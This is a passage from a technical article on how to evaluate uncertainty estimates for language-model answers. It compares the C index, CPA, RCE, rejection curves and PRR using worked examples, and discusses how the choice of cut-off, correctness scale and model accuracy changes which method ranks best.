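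RCE's developers acknowledge that nobody has thoroughly analysed the estimator's statistical properties, and *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review, repeats the criticism. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, nevertheless includes RCE among the measures of calibration. The indication diagram seems more useful than the single RCE value, especially if the evaluator prints each bin's average correctness beside it. Readers could then see whether two bins differ slightly, such as 71% and 69%, or widely, such as 95% and 20%.

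### The C index

The C index comes from medical research on survival times. It is the share of pairs that uncertainty orders properly, out of all pairs of answers with different correctness scores:

C = Σ s_ij / N,

where the sum runs over those N pairs, i is the better answer of the pair, and s_ij is 1 if i has lower uncertainty, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise. With binary labels this is AUROC.

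The six answers A to F, listed from best to worst, form 15 pairs. The uncertainty measures U and V each order four of these pairs wrongly, so both have a C index of 11/15, or 0.733. Both also have a CPA of 0.771.

Because CPA gives more weight to pairs that are far apart in correctness, it can disagree with the C index about which of two uncertainty scores is better:

| Order, most confident first | C index | CPA |
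|---|---|---|
| C, B, A, F, E, D | 9/15 = 0.60 | 27/35 = 0.77 |
| B, C, D, E, F, A | 10/15 = 0.67 | 20/35 = 0.57 |

The order starting with C has six pairs wrong, all among answers of similar quality, while the order starting with B has five wrong because it puts the best answer last. Gneiting and Walz prefer CPA's weighting because the order of two very different outcomes usually matters more in practice. This is a good argument when the correctness score is trustworthy. But if ROUGE-L scores a correct short answer 1 and a correct full-sentence answer 0.29, the answers differ only in wording, and CPA still gives the pair more weight because of the large gap in scores.

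Without ties, the C index equals (1 + τ_K)/2, where τ_K is Kendall's rank correlation. CPA has the same relation to Spearman's correlation. Unlike CPA, the C index isn't an average of AUROC values with fixed weights, because such an average counts a pair of answers at every cut-off between their scores, while the C index counts each pair once.

The C index also depends more than CPA does on how finely the evaluator grades correctness. In the jointly normal example with a correlation of 0.5, both measures equal the AUROC of 0.730 when there are two equally common grades. As the grades become finer, the C index drops to 0.667, while CPA rises only to 0.741. An LLM judge that grades from 0 to 100 would therefore tend to produce a lower C index than one that only passes or fails answers, even if the uncertainty score is equally informative. When the number of grades is arbitrary, Walz and colleagues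 recommend their measure CMA, which behaves like CPA here.

Having many tied correctness scores is less of a problem for the C index. In the example where 90 of 100 answers are perfect, 900 of the 945 pairs it compares contain one perfect and one imperfect answer. Like CMA and unlike CPA, the C index therefore mostly measures whether uncertainty detects imperfect answers.

The C index and CMA avoid the odd results that RCE gives in extreme cases. Both give 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect separator, with or without ties in uncertainty. Walz and colleagues also extend DeLong's method from binary labels to graded ones, which provides a significance test for comparing two uncertainty scores on the same answers. In simulations with two equally good predictors, the test had the correct false positive rate even in fairly small samples. A common substitute, which treats Spearman's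 correlation as an ordinary correlation, produced too many false positives at every sample size.

### Rejection curves

Rejection curves are closer to how a deployed system might use uncertainty. The evaluator removes the most uncertain answers one by one and plots the average correctness of those that remain. If Q_k is the average for the k most confident answers out of n, the area under the curve is

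AUC = (1/n) Σ_k Q_k.

With right-or-wrong labels this is the AUARC. The same calculation works with a graded score, so no cut-off is needed. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area with two reference curves:

PRR = (AUC_unc − AUC_rnd) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_rnd),

where "unc" stands for the uncertainty score, "rnd" for rejection at random, and "oracle" for rejecting the worst answers first. The expected area for random rejection is the average correctness of all the answers. PRR is 1 for the oracle, 0 for random rejection and negative for anything worse than random.

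The six answers have correctness scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.5.

| Answers kept | Oracle | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Area | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| PRR | 1 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PRR up to 50% rejection | 1 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

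U and V tie on CPA and on the C index, but V has the higher PRR when it is computed over the full curve. The most confident answer contributes to all six averages and the least confident to only one, so V scores higher for putting A and B first. In a large sample, the most confident tenth of the answers has about a third of the total weight, while the less confident half has only 15%.

The result is reversed over the first half of the curve, because U rejects the two worst answers first. The order of the most confident half of the answers has no effect there, since the system rejects none of them.

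Many papers stop at 50% rejection. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) and *ReDAct* (2026), which studies LLM agents, do so because heavy rejection can artificially inflate quality. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) describes rejecting more than half of the answers as impractical in most applications. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% for one speech dataset and 30% for another, to reflect how common hallucinations are in each.

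These are sensible reasons, but U and V show that the stopping point can determine which score looks better, much as τ can for AUROC. The stopping point at least has a practical meaning, as the largest share of answers the system could acceptably reject. A paper should fix it in advance or plot the whole curve.

### Dependence on the model's accuracy

PRR corrects for AUARC's dependence on the model's accuracy by subtracting the area for random rejection and dividing by the best possible gain over random rejection. Bakman and colleagues chose PRR as their main measure because this correction makes it resilient to an imbalance between correct and incorrect answers. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a paper on systems of several LLM agents, makes the stronger claim that the correction makes PRR independent of the base accuracy.

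The claim of independence is too strong. For example, a two-valued uncertainty score that assigns the high value to 80% of incorrect answers and 20% of correct ones has an AUROC of 0.80 at any accuracy. If the system rejects tied answers in random order, the score's results on the other measures are as follows.

| Share correct | AUROC | AUARC | PRR | PRR up to 50% rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
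| 10% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

PRR changes with accuracy far less than AUARC does, but it still changes, and the 50% limit reverses the direction of the change. PRR values from models with very different accuracies are therefore not directly comparable. This matters less when comparing uncertainty scores on one model's answers, because all the scores share the same random and oracle curves. For the same reason, PRR and the area under the curve rank those scores identically if both cover the same part of the curve.

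PRR can still depend on the correctness cut-off. Bakman et al. and *PropUQ-MAS* both apply it to right-or-wrong labels. If such labels come from a graded score, they depend on τ as much as the labels for AUROC do.

PRR depends on the size of the graded scores as well as their order. Squaring the six correctness scores leaves the answers in the same order, so CPA and the C index don't change, but over the full curve, U's PRR falls from 0.38 to 0.20 and V's rises from 0.71 to 0.81. RCE has a similar weakness because it also averages correctness scores. An answer that always scores 0.6 has a higher average than one with an even chance of scoring 1 or 0 (0.6 against 0.5), but a lower average once the scores are squared (0.36 against 0.5). An average is easy to interpret when the score is the share of claims that are true, but less so for ROUGE-L or cosine similarity, where equal increases in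 the score needn't mean equal gains in correctness.

### Do these measures rank methods differently?

AUROC and AUARC can rank uncertainty scores differently. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports both. Among seven of its uncertainty scores, BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's own assessment, has the highest AUROC (0.723) but only the fourth-highest AUARC (0.261). Perplexity has a similar AUROC (0.710) but a higher AUARC (0.298), and the gap in AUARC is several times the reported errors. AUARC gives the most confident answers extra weight, so presumably the answers with the lowest perplexity are more often correct than those with the highest BSDetector confidence. Avoiding a cut-off doesn't explain the difference, because AUARC uses binary labels too.

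Grading tasks allow a more direct comparison because grades have a natural order. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models grade student work on 14 questions in subjects such as chemistry and essay writing, using scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. They sampled five grades per piece of work and computed 14 uncertainty scores. For AUROC, a grade counts as correct only if it matches the reference grade. The C index instead measures whether larger grading errors have higher uncertainty. The paper also reports AUERC, the area under a rejection curve that plots the average size of the remaining errors, so lower values are better.

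The table gives each score's average rank across models, questions and prompts, where 1 is best. Max-agree-rate and first–second distance measure how dominant the most common grade is.

| Uncertainty score | AUROC | C index | AUARC | AUERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sampled grades | 4.71 | 5.44 | 4.91 | 5.50 |
| Max-agree-rate | 4.82 | 5.50 | 5.01 | 5.51 |
| First–second distance | 5.20 | 5.67 | 5.24 | 5.61 |
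| Number of different grades | 5.86 | 6.55 | 5.75 | 6.32 |
| Average word overlap of the explanations | 6.97 | 6.69 | 7.03 | 6.78 |
| Average entailment between the explanations | 7.66 | 7.74 | 7.90 | 8.15 |

The top five methods rank in the same order on all four measures. The rankings change slightly lower down. For example, average entailment is sixth by AUROC but eighth by the C index. So on these tasks, accounting for the size of the error makes little difference to which methods look best overall.

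This agreement may not carry over to free-form answers. With only four or five possible grades, errors have few possible sizes, so the C index has less room to differ from AUROC. Averaging ranks over so many settings could also hide reversals in individual ones, and Li and colleagues found that rankings varied most between questions. Their use of AUERC is also in some tension with their argument that the distances between grades aren't comparable and that this rules out arithmetic on them, because AUERC averages those distances.

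For open-ended text, the choice of quality measure can change which uncertainty score does best, even without a cut-off. Vashurin and colleagues used PRR to compare uncertainty scores on question answering, translation and summarisation, partly because arbitrary cut-offs had made earlier papers' results hard to compare. For translations by Mistral 7B, simple likelihood-based scores did best when quality was measured with COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, but graph-based scores built on an entailment model did clearly best when it was measured with AlignScore. AlignScore was trained partly on entailment, so it may share some of the entailment model's errors.

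In summarisation, an uncertainty score that compares the summary's probability with and without the source text far outperformed the others when ROUGE-L measured quality. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that this result reflects the limitations of ROUGE-L, so they rely mainly on AlignScore and COMET and keep the word-overlap measures for comparison with earlier work.
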